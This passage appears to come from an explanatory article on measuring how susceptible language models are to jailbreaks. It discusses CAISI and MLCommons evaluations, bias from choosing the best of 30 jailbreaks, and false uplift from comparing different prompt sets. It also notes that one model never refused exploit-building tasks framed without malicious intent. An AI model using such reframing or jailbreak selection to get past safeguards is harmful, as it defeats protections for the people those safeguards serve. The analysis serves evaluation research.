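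The announcement also describes DeepSeek's models as "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks". This claim is about the jailbreak's effect, so it depends on the baseline rates, which the announcement doesn't give. If R1-0528 answered 90% of the requests in plain form and the US models answered 1%, the jailbreak added 4 points to R1-0528's rate and 7 points to theirs, making the US models more susceptible by uplift. If R1-0528 refused nearly everything in plain form, the jailbreak added more than 80 points and the claim is right.

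CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, is better suited to the question because it also tests unmodified requests. CAISI sent each model 30 hacking requests, all with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and recorded how often the model complied. CAISI then repeated the test with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 complied with a low percentage of the requests in both conditions. The report shows the rates in a chart but doesn't give their values in the text, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

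Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks biases the measured uplift upward. If the model complied with each request 10% of the time, no jailbreak changed this, and every attempt were independent, the most successful jailbreak would still work on about 22% of the 30 requests on average, an apparent uplift of 12 points. The bias would be smaller if the model tended to comply with the same few requests every time. In its separate tests of attacks that hijack AI agents, CAISI removed this bias by choosing the best attack on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. It doesn't describe such a split for the malicious requests.

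CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each response contained, and the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers to the hacking requests. The selection bias makes this finding more convincing, because a bias that favors the attack can't easily explain a result in which the attack did worse.

The low baseline applies only to openly malicious requests like these. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, with no overtly malicious framing, the model never refused. An attacker who can present a task that way doesn't need a jailbreak, and a suite of only openly malicious requests would miss this lack of refusals.

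CAISI considers GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4, which it tested under the same conditions. The MLCommons benchmark found negative gaps for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results don't necessarily conflict, because CAISI used the best jailbreak for each model, while MLCommons averaged over eleven attacks. A model with one serious weakness can therefore do badly in CAISI's test and well in the MLCommons benchmark. The two evaluations also used different requests and judges.

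The CAISI report also compares US models tested with the filters that ordinary users encounter to Chinese models tested without any added filters, as they would run on someone's own hardware. This comparison is realistic about what attackers face, but a difference in uplift between the two groups might come from the filters, so it wouldn't show that one group's models had learned to refuse more reliably.

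### Rates from different prompt sets

Developers publish system cards, which report safety tests and other results, when they release new models. If a card reports a low rate of harmful outputs on a standard set of harmful requests and a higher rate on a separate jailbreak test, the difference doesn't measure how much the jailbreaks raised the rate.

Latif and colleagues' results show how large the error could be. They tested two versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on plain requests from two benchmarks, with no attack applied. The standard version gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of the requests from SORRY-Bench and 9.8% of those from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. For the reasoning version, the rates were 7.6% and 15.3%. Treating the SORRY-Bench rate as the baseline and the AILuminate rate as the result of an attack would give a false uplift of about 6 percentage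 points for the standard version and 8 for the reasoning version.
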